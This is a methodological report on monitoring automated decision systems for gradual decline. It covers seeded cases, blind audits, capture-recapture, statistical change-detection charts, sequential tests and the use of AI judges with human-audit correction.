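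Seeded cases are an efficient way to monitor reviewers. If *d* falls from 80% to 40%, about 18 seeded cases in each period give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the same probability takes about 230 in each period.

The method's greatest weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make both the system and the reviewers look better than they are. If reviewers catch 45% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the true error rate in the example is 5.3%, not 3.6%, and the rate of escaped errors is 3.7%, nearly twice the estimate.

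Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make seeded cases. One is to change the system's answer in a case where the right answer is known, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce unnatural mistakes. The other is to reuse real errors that people corrected in the past. These look natural, but because people caught them all, they are probably easier to spot than the errors people missed. An organisation can reduce this bias by including errors that reviewers missed and a blind audit later found.

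Planting many errors can also make reviewers seem better than they usually are, because people notice common errors more readily than rare ones. If 2% of a system's decisions are wrong and an organisation adds seeded errors equal to 5% of the caseload, reviewers see errors more than three times as often as usual. Seeding errors at a low, steady rate is therefore safer than adding them in a short burst.

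Sometimes a software fault introduces the errors, as with the wrong risk scores De-Arteaga and colleagues studied in Allegheny County. An investigator who learns of a past fault can look for similar evidence in old records without deceiving anyone, but can't control how many errors there were or how hard they were to catch.

### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have long used seeded cases. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener suspects a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was an added image. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. Airports typically add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags.

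The largest test of the method covers about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more real items. Those whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting the item in a covert test.

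But the scores were too high to use as a direct estimate of *d*. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. They consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners or tracking detection over time.

The gap may exist partly because many projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from one airport. The researchers deliberately included more missed threats than usual (a quarter of the sample instead of about a tenth) and corrected for this in their results. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. The share was 65% when the software had placed the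 threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. For example, some images showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

Scores are also hard to compare over time. Buser and colleagues found that the average score rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. The data can't separate the two explanations. In an office that reuses its seeded cases, reviewers' growing familiarity with them could hide a real decline in *d*. If the office replaces the cases, the new ones may be harder or easier, so it can use some old and new cases together for a while to measure the difference.

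Scoring individual reviewers takes many more cases than scoring a team. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took an average of 214 projected threats. The requirement grew as scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 projected threats per person, more than any screener had seen.

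### When reviewers recognise the test

A covert test measures how people ordinarily work only if they don't know they are being tested. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a case where secrecy seems to have failed. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had local staff arrange about 6,500 covert tests a year. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports, and screeners performed worse than in the local tests.

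TSA officials already suspected that screeners knew about some of the tests, because certain airports had unusually high scores. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers screeners would not recognise. The gap between the contractor's results and the local ones narrowed over the next six months, after headquarters discussed the findings with local managers.

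GAO also found that a testing programme can stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. While airports were installing new X-ray machines, software problems forced some to switch off threat projection for long periods. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results, and the TSA had no process to check whether every airport had reported. New equipment can change how well people detect threats, so these airports lacked test results when they particularly needed them. GAO reported in 2019 that the TSA had since taken steps to improve its covert tests.

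A forensic laboratory in Houston, Texas, has tried harder than most organisations to disguise its tests. It sends its analysts fake cases through the police property room, with invented names and police case numbers. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 test cases between September 2015 and December 2018 and recognised 51 of them as tests.

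The clues that a case was a test were often small. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, several blood samples had consecutive case numbers, and one crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. To make the tests harder to recognise, staff in the quality division began writing with their other hand and asked the police for drugs and guns that were due for destruction. The laboratory also gave a gift card to any analyst who correctly identified a test and charged one dollar for a wrong guess. The reward encouraged analysts to report their suspicions, though Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts unusually alert to the programme.

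All 901 results were satisfactory. If we exclude the 51 recognised cases and another 40 in which analysts knew they were being checked, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 0.4%. The bound applies only to cases like the test cases and to the laboratory's definition of success. For example, a fingerprint-processing case could pass even if the analyst developed no prints, as long as they used the right technique.

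People may perform better on tests they know about than in their ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently in declared tests, and that these tests are often too easy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories missed findings and reported false ones more often in blind tests than in declared tests.

### Estimating what two readers both missed

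Two people who independently check the same cases can estimate how many errors they both missed. George Pólya posed this problem for two proofreaders in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976).

Suppose auditor A finds 60 errors, auditor B finds 50, and 30 errors appear on both lists. A found 30 of B's 50 errors, or 60%. If A is equally good at finding the errors that B missed, then A's 60 errors are 60% of the total, which must be 100. In general,

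estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors found by both

One auditor found 60 errors and the other found 50, including 30 that both found, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they found 80 different errors, so both missed about 20. Allowing for chance alone, the total could be anywhere between about 84 and 116. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives a mathematical justification for the formula.

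Epidemiologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count cases that are missing from official records. Its central assumption is that the two sources are independent, so the second auditor is no more likely to find an error the first one found than an error the first one missed. Auditors often violate this assumption even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are easier to find than others.

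Suppose there are 200 errors, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. Each auditor has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each finds 100 errors, 82 of which are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 122. The auditors have found 118 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about four, when they had missed 82.

Shared habits have the same effect. If both auditors learned the same mistaken reading of a rule, neither will find the errors it hides, and the estimate will omit them. Auditors who have seen the system's answer will also tend to accept the same plausible mistakes. The estimate is then too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for hospital records and disease registers that rely on the same doctors. The estimate can also be too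 high if each auditor tends to find errors the other misses, for example because they specialise in different kinds of error.

Researchers who have only two sources can't directly test whether those sources are independent, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. The French review recommends at least three sources for this reason. Another remedy is to merge sources that clearly depend on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did this with two closely linked sets of official death records, then compared the combined set with church records. In an audit, two reviewers who work from the system's recommendation could count as one source, and an auditor who never sees the recommendation could be the other.

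The estimate is safest treated as a minimum, because the usual kind of dependence between readers makes it too low. If two readers find few of the same errors, that is strong evidence that many remain, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain.

### When the auditors are wrong

All these methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), a history of software for searching legal documents, reports that senior adjudicators in a 2009 evaluation were shocked by "flagrant errors" in the labels supplied by law students and professional reviewers. *FAST$^2$* (2017) cites an estimate that a human reviewer finds about 70% of the relevant documents, and that about 70% of the documents the reviewer selects are relevant. In the X-ray study, the hospitals' radiologists rejected a quarter of the misses that the outside radiologist identified.

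Such mistakes can make drift look smaller than it is. Let *s* be the share of wrong decisions that auditors recognise and *f* the share of right decisions that they mistakenly call wrong. The audit will then show an error rate of

measured rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose auditors catch 70% of errors (*s*) and wrongly fault 1% of correct decisions (*f*). A true error rate of 2% is then measured as 2.4%, and a true rate of 4% as 3.8%, so when the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises by less than 60%. The wrongly faulted decisions add almost a percentage point to the measured rate, which matters a great deal when real errors are rare.

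A common safeguard is to have two people decide each case and a third settle any disagreement. To save time, the third person can check only the cases in which an auditor disagreed with the system. This misses errors the auditors overlooked, so a second auditor should also check some of the cases in which everyone agreed.

Auditors who can see the system's answer may defer to it, which lowers *s*. Even if the form omits the answer, a letter to the applicant or a status code may reveal it. An organisation can test for deference by showing the system's answer in a random half of the audited cases and hiding it in the rest. If auditors find errors in 3% of cases where the answer was hidden and 1% of cases where it was shown, they are probably deferring to the system.

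In the Houston laboratory's firearms section, an examiner checking a colleague's work can normally see the colleague's notes. The section hid the notes in 40 checks, and the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of them. They settled all eight by discussing the evidence, without a third examiner. Hundl and colleagues don't give the rate of disagreement in ordinary checks, so the effect of hiding the notes is unknown.

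Even the expected answer for a seeded case can be wrong. In one Houston test, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that the quality division thought contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

### Outcomes that are missing or distorted

Later outcomes can provide labels without auditors, but often for only some cases. For example, a lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

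If a lender's system starts to refuse more applicants who would have repaid, the default rate among approved applicants may stay the same or even fall. Someone checking only the repayment records would then see no sign that the system had got worse.

The most direct way to measure how many refusals are mistaken is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the system would refuse. If the lender approves 150 of the 3,000 refused applicants and 90 of them repay, about 60% of the refusals were mistaken, give or take eight percentage points. The lender loses money on the other 60 loans, and those borrowers may suffer for years from a debt they couldn't afford. The lender can limit the harm by using small loans and excluding the riskiest applicants, but then it can't estimate the error rate among the applicants it excluded.

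Other solutions are cheaper but need stronger assumptions. The lender could look up whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan from another company, but people who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't. It could also ask auditors to decide refused applications again. Auditors can judge whether a refusal followed the lender's policy, but they can't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

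Sometimes a decision changes the outcome used to check it. Suppose a hospital's system flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would be admitted within 90 days without extra help. If nurses call the flagged patients and prevent a quarter of those admissions, 150 remain, and the system appears to have been right for 15% of the patients it flagged. If the nurses improve and prevent half, the figure falls to 10%, even though the system's predictions are as good as before. Cutting the nursing programme would raise the figure again without making the predictions any better.

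A decision can also create the evidence that supports it. If a bank freezes an account because its software predicts financial trouble, the freeze may cause the customer to miss payments, and the records will then confirm the prediction.

To remove these effects, an organisation can leave a random group of people out of the intervention and use their outcomes to judge the system. This is hard to defend if the intervention is known to help, but easier when there are too few nurses for every flagged patient, since a lottery may be as fair as any other way of choosing. Where no such group is acceptable, the organisation should at least record who received the intervention and when it changed, so that analysts don't mistake a better nursing programme for drift.

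### Review times and agreement rates

Many organisations track how long reviewers spend on each case because their software already records it. Very short times can be convincing evidence of poor review, since nobody can read a 40-page file in ten seconds. Long times are weak evidence of good review, because a reviewer may have left the file open over lunch or read it carefully and still missed the error.

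Review times are more useful when combined with seeded cases. If an office's reviewers catch 70% of seeded errors when they spend more than five minutes on a case and 20% when they spend less than one, a fall in review time is a meaningful warning in that office. The comparison should use seeded cases of similar difficulty, because people spend longer on hard cases.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI system that wrote software. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could have exposed the defects.

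High agreement between reviewers and the system is simply a low override rate, so it can't show that the system is sound.

Agreement between two reviewers has a similar flaw when errors are rare. If each reviewer flags a random 2% of cases without reading any of them, the two will still agree on about 96% of cases. It is better to measure agreement only on the cases that at least one of them flagged. Suppose each reviewer flags 20 of 1,000 cases, and ten of those are the same. They agree on 98% of all cases, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them flagged. If this second figure falls over time, at least one reviewer has become less consistent. Even if it stays high, both reviewers may be making the same mistakes.

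### Cost, ethics and choice of method

The table assumes that each case takes eight minutes to decide.

| Method | What it measures | Staff time | Most likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit of 1,400 cases | *e* directly, *d* roughly | 187 hours | Auditors miss errors or invent them |
| 100 seeded cases | *d* directly, *e* by calculation | 13 hours, plus preparation | Planted errors are too easy, so *d* looks too high |
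| Two blind readings of 1,400 cases | *e*, including errors both readers missed | 373 hours | Both readers miss the same errors, so *e* looks too low |
| Later outcomes | *e*, where outcomes exist | Little | Outcomes are missing or changed by the decision |

Preparing test cases can cost more than the reviewers' time. The Houston laboratory spent about $16,000 on its first 400 tubes of blood with known alcohol levels. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs, which aims for test cases equal to 5% of completed work, needs at least two full-time staff. Seeding electronic files should be cheaper, but someone still has to write believable cases and confirm the right answers.

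A blind audit exposes personal files to more people but involves no deception. It also uncovers wrong decisions about real people, whom the organisation should then help. If an audit samples 1,400 of 100,000 decisions and finds 28 errors, about 2,000 people may be affected, and correcting only the 28 would be hard to justify.

The more serious risk of seeded cases is that a planted error reaches a real person. If a benefits agency tests its staff by changing a real claimant's approval to a refusal and the reviewer misses it, the claimant could lose income. Invented cases are safer, but they can still trigger payments, enter official statistics or become training data for the system's next version.

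The Houston laboratory designed safeguards against this risk. It registered volunteers' fingerprints under false names in a local database. It limited those tests to property and other nonviolent crimes, because its rules kept prints from such cases out of state and federal searches. It used an internal list of DNA profiles to keep test samples out of the national DNA database. It also told the police officers named on test requests about the tests, so that they would not expose them if an analyst called.

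An automated decision system needs an equivalent barrier. The software should mark every seeded case in a field that reviewers can't see and block any payment, letter or penalty for a marked case, whatever the reviewer decides. If the test uses a real person's file, the real decision should go ahead separately and on time. Managers should tell reviewers that the programme exists, but not which cases belong to it.

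A blind audit is usually the better choice for an organisation that can afford only one method, because it uses real errors and doesn't depend on how well someone imitates them. Seeded cases are useful between audits, since a few dozen can reveal a large fall in *d* long before an audit would. An outside investigator can rarely plant cases but can often ask for a random sample of files. The request should cover decisions that nobody reviewed and include the system's original answers, and the investigator or a trusted third party should draw the sample.

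## Choosing a statistical test for slow change

A blind audit gives an error rate every week, and someone has to decide how high a rate justifies an alarm. A more sensitive rule shortens the detection delay, the time from the start of a decline to the first alarm, but produces more false alarms, which are alarms raised while the system still performs as well as its baseline. With the same audits and about the same number of false alarms, a rule that adds up evidence over many weeks finds a slow decline sooner than one that judges each week separately.

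### A limit for each week

In the running example, auditors check 1,000 decisions a week while the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. The simplest rule raises an alarm when one week's audited rate is more than three standard errors above 2%. If the system never gets worse and the audited rates follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of weeks will exceed that threshold, so the rule gives a false alarm about once every 740 weeks. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives one in 370 for the usual two-sided chart, which also raises an alarm when results are unusually low.

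The average run length is the average time until a chart raises an alarm. In its manual, SAS, a statistical software company, advises choosing a chart whose average run length is long when nothing has changed and short after a change. Even if false alarms come an average of 740 weeks (about 14 years) apart, one can come early. The chance of a false alarm is the same every week, so there is about a 7% chance of at least one in the first year.

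During the decline, the median first alarm comes in week 17. The rule is slow because it tests each week's count separately. Suppose the auditors find 28, 27 and 29 errors in three successive weeks, when 20 a week would be normal. None of these counts reaches the 34 needed for an alarm, but their total of 84 is more than three standard errors above the expected 60.

### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

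S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the audited rate in week t minus the baseline rate, divided by the standard error at the baseline. The formula subtracts an allowance, k, each week, so S tends to fall back to zero while the system is stable. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. The table uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 and assumes that each audit result exactly matches the true error rate.

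| Week | Error rate | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.20% | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2.40% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 2.55% | 1.24 | 0.74 | 2.82 |
| 13 | 2.65% | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.65 |
| 14 | 2.70% | 1.58 | 1.08 | 5.73 |

This expected path crosses the limit in week 14, but real audit results scatter around it. If the auditors found only 18 errors in week 8, z would be −0.45 and S would return to zero. Because S can't go below zero, a year of good results doesn't delay the detection of a later decline. In the early weeks, chance can lift S above the expected path but can't push it below zero, so the median first alarm comes slightly before week 14.

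When the system is stable, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks, a little less often than the three-standard-error rule. A good approximation for the average number of weeks between false alarms is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

which gives 938 for k = 0.5 and h = 5. The limit h can be raised at little cost:

| h | Average weeks between false alarms | Expected path crosses in |
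|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 120 | week 12 |
| 4 | about 340 | week 13 |
| 5 | about 930 | week 14 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | week 16 |

The usual advice is to set k to half the shift that matters most, measured in standard errors. With k = 0.5, the chart is best at detecting a lasting rise of one standard error, or 0.44 points. A slow decline has no single size, but the exact choice of k matters little here because a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8.5 has a similar false alarm rate and crosses its limit at about the same time.

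Adding up evidence helps even more when the audits are small. The next table gives the median first alarm for the weekly limit and the expected path for the CUSUM, with the extra wrong decisions up to that week in brackets.

| Rule | 1,000 audits a week | 200 audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-error limit | week 17 (765) | week 31 (2,480) |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 | week 14 (525) | week 24 (1,500) |

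Cutting audits by 80% means the CUSUM detects the drift ten weeks later, during which time the system makes about 1,000 more wrong decisions. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a wrong decision compares with the expense of an audit.

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when the auditors find few errors, because very high error counts are more common than a normal curve predicts. For the weekly limit with 1,000 audits, an exact calculation gives one false alarm about every 410 weeks, not every 740. With 200 audits, where the auditors expect only four errors, it gives one about every 130 weeks. The CUSUM is less affected because sums over several weeks are closer to normal. For small samples, an analyst should calculate the limits from the binomial distribution or simulate them.

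An inaccurate baseline is a more serious problem. Suppose the 2% came from a single week's audit and is one standard error too low. Then z averages 1 even if the system is stable, and the chart gives a false alarm after about ten weeks on average. If the baseline came from 10,000 audits and is also one standard error too low, the average time to a false alarm is about 95 weeks, still far short of the 930 weeks expected with an accurate baseline. This is another reason to measure the baseline thoroughly or to use limits that allow for its uncertainty.

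### Weighted averages and adaptive windows

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also combines evidence from many weeks but gives the most weight to the latest:

W(t) = λ × z(t) + (1 − λ) × W(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, the three most recent weekly results have weights of 20%, 16% and 12.8%, starting with the latest. When the system is stable, W has a standard deviation of √(λ / (2 − λ)), or one third, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations equals 1. The expected path in the running example crosses this limit in week 13, and the chart gives roughly one false alarm in 1,100 weeks.

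An EWMA performs about as well as the CUSUM, so the choice between them depends on how people will use the chart. The EWMA is easier to explain because it can be plotted as a smoothed error rate in percentage points. Unlike the CUSUM statistic S, it also gives a reasonable estimate of recent performance. However, a run of unusually good weeks can pull the EWMA below the baseline, so it has further to climb when performance begins to decline. *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024) provides free software that calculates run lengths for both charts, including when the underlying mean drifts steadily.

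Unlike both charts, adaptive-window detectors don't need a known baseline. The best-known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older results. While nothing changes, the window grows, so it can detect smaller differences.

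A detector that sets its own window length spares the analyst from choosing one. It suits a model that retrains automatically, because it identifies which data are still relevant. But each detected change moves the baseline, so an organisation that uses such a detector for slow decline should log every reported change and keep comparing the system's current performance with its original performance.

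### Tests that allow constant checking

A control chart will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. That is acceptable when an alarm leads to a closer look, but less so when it leads a regulator to open a case or a hospital to withdraw a system. In those cases, the regulator or hospital may want to limit the chance of *ever* getting a false alarm.

Ordinary significance tests don't keep the false alarm rate at its intended level if the analyst keeps repeating them. A 5% test on each week's new sample has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far at each check doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream of zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6 and calculated an ordinary 90% lower bound on that average. The bound was wrong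 about 10% of the time when they checked it once, as intended, but when they checked it continually as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

The analyst could divide the 10% among all the looks, for example in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th look. By look 52, however, the test would have to meet a false alarm level of about 0.002%. This is wasteful because successive looks share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Their test works as follows:

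1. The analyst chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each decision, such as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The expected loss is called the risk, which in this case is the error rate.
2. From labelled baseline cases, the analyst calculates an upper bound U on the original risk.
3. As new labels arrive, the analyst updates a lower bound L(t) on the running risk, the average of the risks from the start of monitoring to time t.
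4. The alarm goes off when L(t) > U + ε, where ε is the largest rise the organisation will tolerate.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The proof assumes independent cases and a loss with a fixed range, but nothing about how the data change. The guarantee still holds if labels arrive late or in batches.

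The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Over 50 repetitions, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed performance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. They also simulated drift by changing the mix of cases after every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise in error.

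### Why a running average is slow

The running risk, the average error rate since monitoring began, gives the first week as much weight as the latest. This is a serious weakness when performance declines slowly. In the running example with a tolerance of one point, the current error rate passes 3% after week 20, but the average passes it only after week 39, when the current rate is almost 4%. If monitoring began with a stable year, the average doesn't pass 3% until week 70 of the decline, when the current rate is 5.5%.

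The bounds add further delay. If auditors found 20 errors in 1,000 baseline cases, the 95% upper bound on the original rate is about 2.9%, so the alarm line is at 3.9%. Even if the lower bound had no uncertainty, the running average wouldn't reach that line until week 75. With 10,000 baseline cases, the upper bound falls to about 2.25% and the wait shortens to 49 weeks. The CUSUM's task is easier, though, because it tests for any rise above 2% rather than a rise of more than one point.

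Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This reduces the delay because the later tests don't include the early good weeks. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average of 930 weeks, as with the CUSUM, δ would have to be about 0.1%. The method no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, so it is a kind of control chart.

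Small declines take longer to detect, even with restarts. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show that the expected delay for a related method varies inversely with the size of the decline.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their method can be understood as a bet against the claim that the system is good enough. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 3%. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes part of it on each audited decision, so the money changes by the rule

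M(t) = M(t−1) × [1 + λ(t) × (loss(t) − 0.03)]

where λ(t) sets the size of the stake and may depend only on earlier results. A gambler who expects an error rate of 4% would choose λ = 0.34. Each wrong decision then multiplies the money by 1.33, and each right one multiplies it by 0.99. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. If the true rate is a steady 4%, the gambler typically gets there after about 1,900 audited decisions, or two weeks of audits.

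Past good performance can still delay detection. In a week with a 2% error rate, the same stakes would typically turn $1 into about one cent, and the gambler would have to win back the loss. A good betting rule therefore stakes very little until errors start to rise. Another option is to reset the money to $1 whenever it drops below $1. This produces a form of CUSUM, which has the same advantage for slow decline and the same eventual false alarms.

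### Using an AI judge to stretch the audits

Human audits are expensive, so an organisation may ask another AI model to check the decisions that its auditors don't reach. This AI judge can label thousands of cases, but its labels may be wrong in a systematic way. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine-made labels with a few true ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

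judged error rate on unaudited cases + (true error rate − judged error rate) on audited cases

The part in brackets measures how far the judge is off and corrects for it.

The correction matters most when the judge shares the system's mistakes. Suppose the system's error rate is 2% and the judge catches 80% of the errors, so it reports 1.6%. The system then starts to misread a rule, which doubles its error rate to 4%, but the judge misreads the rule in the same way and still reports 1.6%. Anyone relying on the judge alone would see no change, as with a count of corrections from tired reviewers.

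Suppose auditors have also checked a random 1,000 of the week's 10,000 decisions and found 40 errors, of which the judge flagged 16. The correction is 4.0% − 1.6%, or 2.4 points, and the estimate is 1.6% + 2.4% = 4.0%. The judge's labels still reduce the standard error from 0.62 to 0.50 points, as much as about 500 extra audits would.

The correction must be measured on current cases. It was only 0.4 points at the start, and an organisation that kept using that figure would now estimate an error rate of 2.0%. A validation study that compared the judge with people before launch therefore cannot replace continuing audits.

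Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in place of the ordinary error rate in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The false alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, as long as true labels arrive at every step, but a bad judge can make the test slower to detect drift. The corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and this wider range loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a weight, which they update according to how closely the judge's labels matched the true ones in earlier data.

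In one set of experiments, one case with a true label and 15 without arrived at each time step. The first system classified images that gradually became noisier, and its average risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The test with a second model as judge raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test with true labels alone did so at about step 800.

The second system was a small language model that answered questions. The researchers gave it harder questions from step 200, and its average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table shows the average alarm time with different judges, from least to most powerful.

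| Judge | Fixed weight | Updated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge, with a fixed weight, gave almost no benefit. The strongest judge, with an updated weight, cut the delay after step 280 by about a third, from about 250 steps to 170. The researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all of these delays.

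The experiment may have included shared mistakes, although it was not designed to test them. The harder questions were ones that another Qwen model had got wrong, so the smallest Qwen judge probably got many of them wrong too. The judge's small size could also explain its poor result.

In the extreme case, the model labels each case with its own answer, so its labels never reveal an error and add nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a loss that also depends on the model's confidence. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone, so the model's confidence contained a little useful information.

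*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no new true labels because it replaces the loss with a signal such as the model's own uncertainty. The test remains valid only if that signal doesn't start to flag too many correct answers, which nobody can confirm without labels. It raised an alarm within 25 steps when the researchers added severe noise to images, and it correctly raised none on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

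In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, this label-free method gave no alarm before the experiment ended. The comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because Schirmer and colleagues designed it for models that keep adapting to new data, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to a fixed model. Schirmer and colleagues warn that the delays may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm. For such uses, they suggest controlling the average time between false alarms instead, as control charts do.

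### When a prediction changes the treatment

Treatment can prevent the outcome that a model predicts, as when nurses call high-risk patients. A hospital could judge the model only on untreated patients, but the result would depend on whom the staff choose to treat.

Suppose a model gives every patient either a 5% or a 40% risk of a complication, and both figures are accurate. The hospital counts a high-risk rating as a prediction that the complication will occur. Staff leave 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients untreated. The model is wrong about 45 of the low-risk patients and 60 of the high-risk ones, an error rate of 10.5%. Without any change in the model, the error rate rises to 15% if staff lose trust in it and leave 200 high-risk patients untreated, and falls to 6.2% if they trust it more and leave only 20 untreated.

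Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated this problem in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024). A CUSUM of the overall error rate gave far too many false alarms when clinicians' trust changed. They instead monitor calibration by comparing predicted and actual risk among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. In the example, the complication rates stay at 5% and 40% however many patients staff treat.

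This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. If clinicians also rely on other recorded facts, such as age, the analyst can compare patients who match on those too. The method also works if untreated patients differ from the rest by an amount that stays constant over time, because the difference then cancels out when the analyst looks for a change.

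One version of the CUSUM allows for an uncertain baseline and a changing mix of patients. After each batch of patients, it simulates many series of outcomes with unchanged calibration, then sets the alarm limit so that the share of simulated series with an alarm does not exceed a planned level. The false alarm rate was too high when the baseline contained few patients, but approached the target as the baseline grew.

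When the decline was worst among high-risk patients, more trust in the model made it harder to detect, because staff treated most of those patients and so removed them from the evidence. When the decline affected both the highest and the lowest predicted risks, trust made little difference, because most low-risk patients remained untreated. Automation complacency in such a hospital can therefore both lower the reviewers' detection rate and remove the patients whose outcomes would show that the model has got worse.

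Detection took longer when calibration worsened gradually over 100 patients than when it worsened all at once. Statistical power also fell by 30% in a scenario where clinicians began to rely on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model's performance declined.

Feng and colleagues then applied the chart to surgical records from the University of California, San Francisco. A fixed model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart used 200 patients as its baseline, started monitoring in December 2019 and gave an alarm in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the mix of surgical patients and their health, so the alarm alone could not identify the cause.

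### Many charts at once

An organisation that monitors 20 groups of people with the weekly limit should expect a false alarm about every 37 weeks instead of every 740. To restore the original rate, it would have to raise the limit from 3 to about 3.8 standard errors. For the CUSUM, raising h from 5 to about 8 has the same effect and, according to the earlier table, delays detection by only two weeks. Splitting the sample is a bigger problem. If 20 equal groups share 1,000 audits a week, each has 50 cases and about one expected error, too few for a normal approximation. It may be better to combine a month of results for each group, or to audit more cases from the groups at greatest risk.

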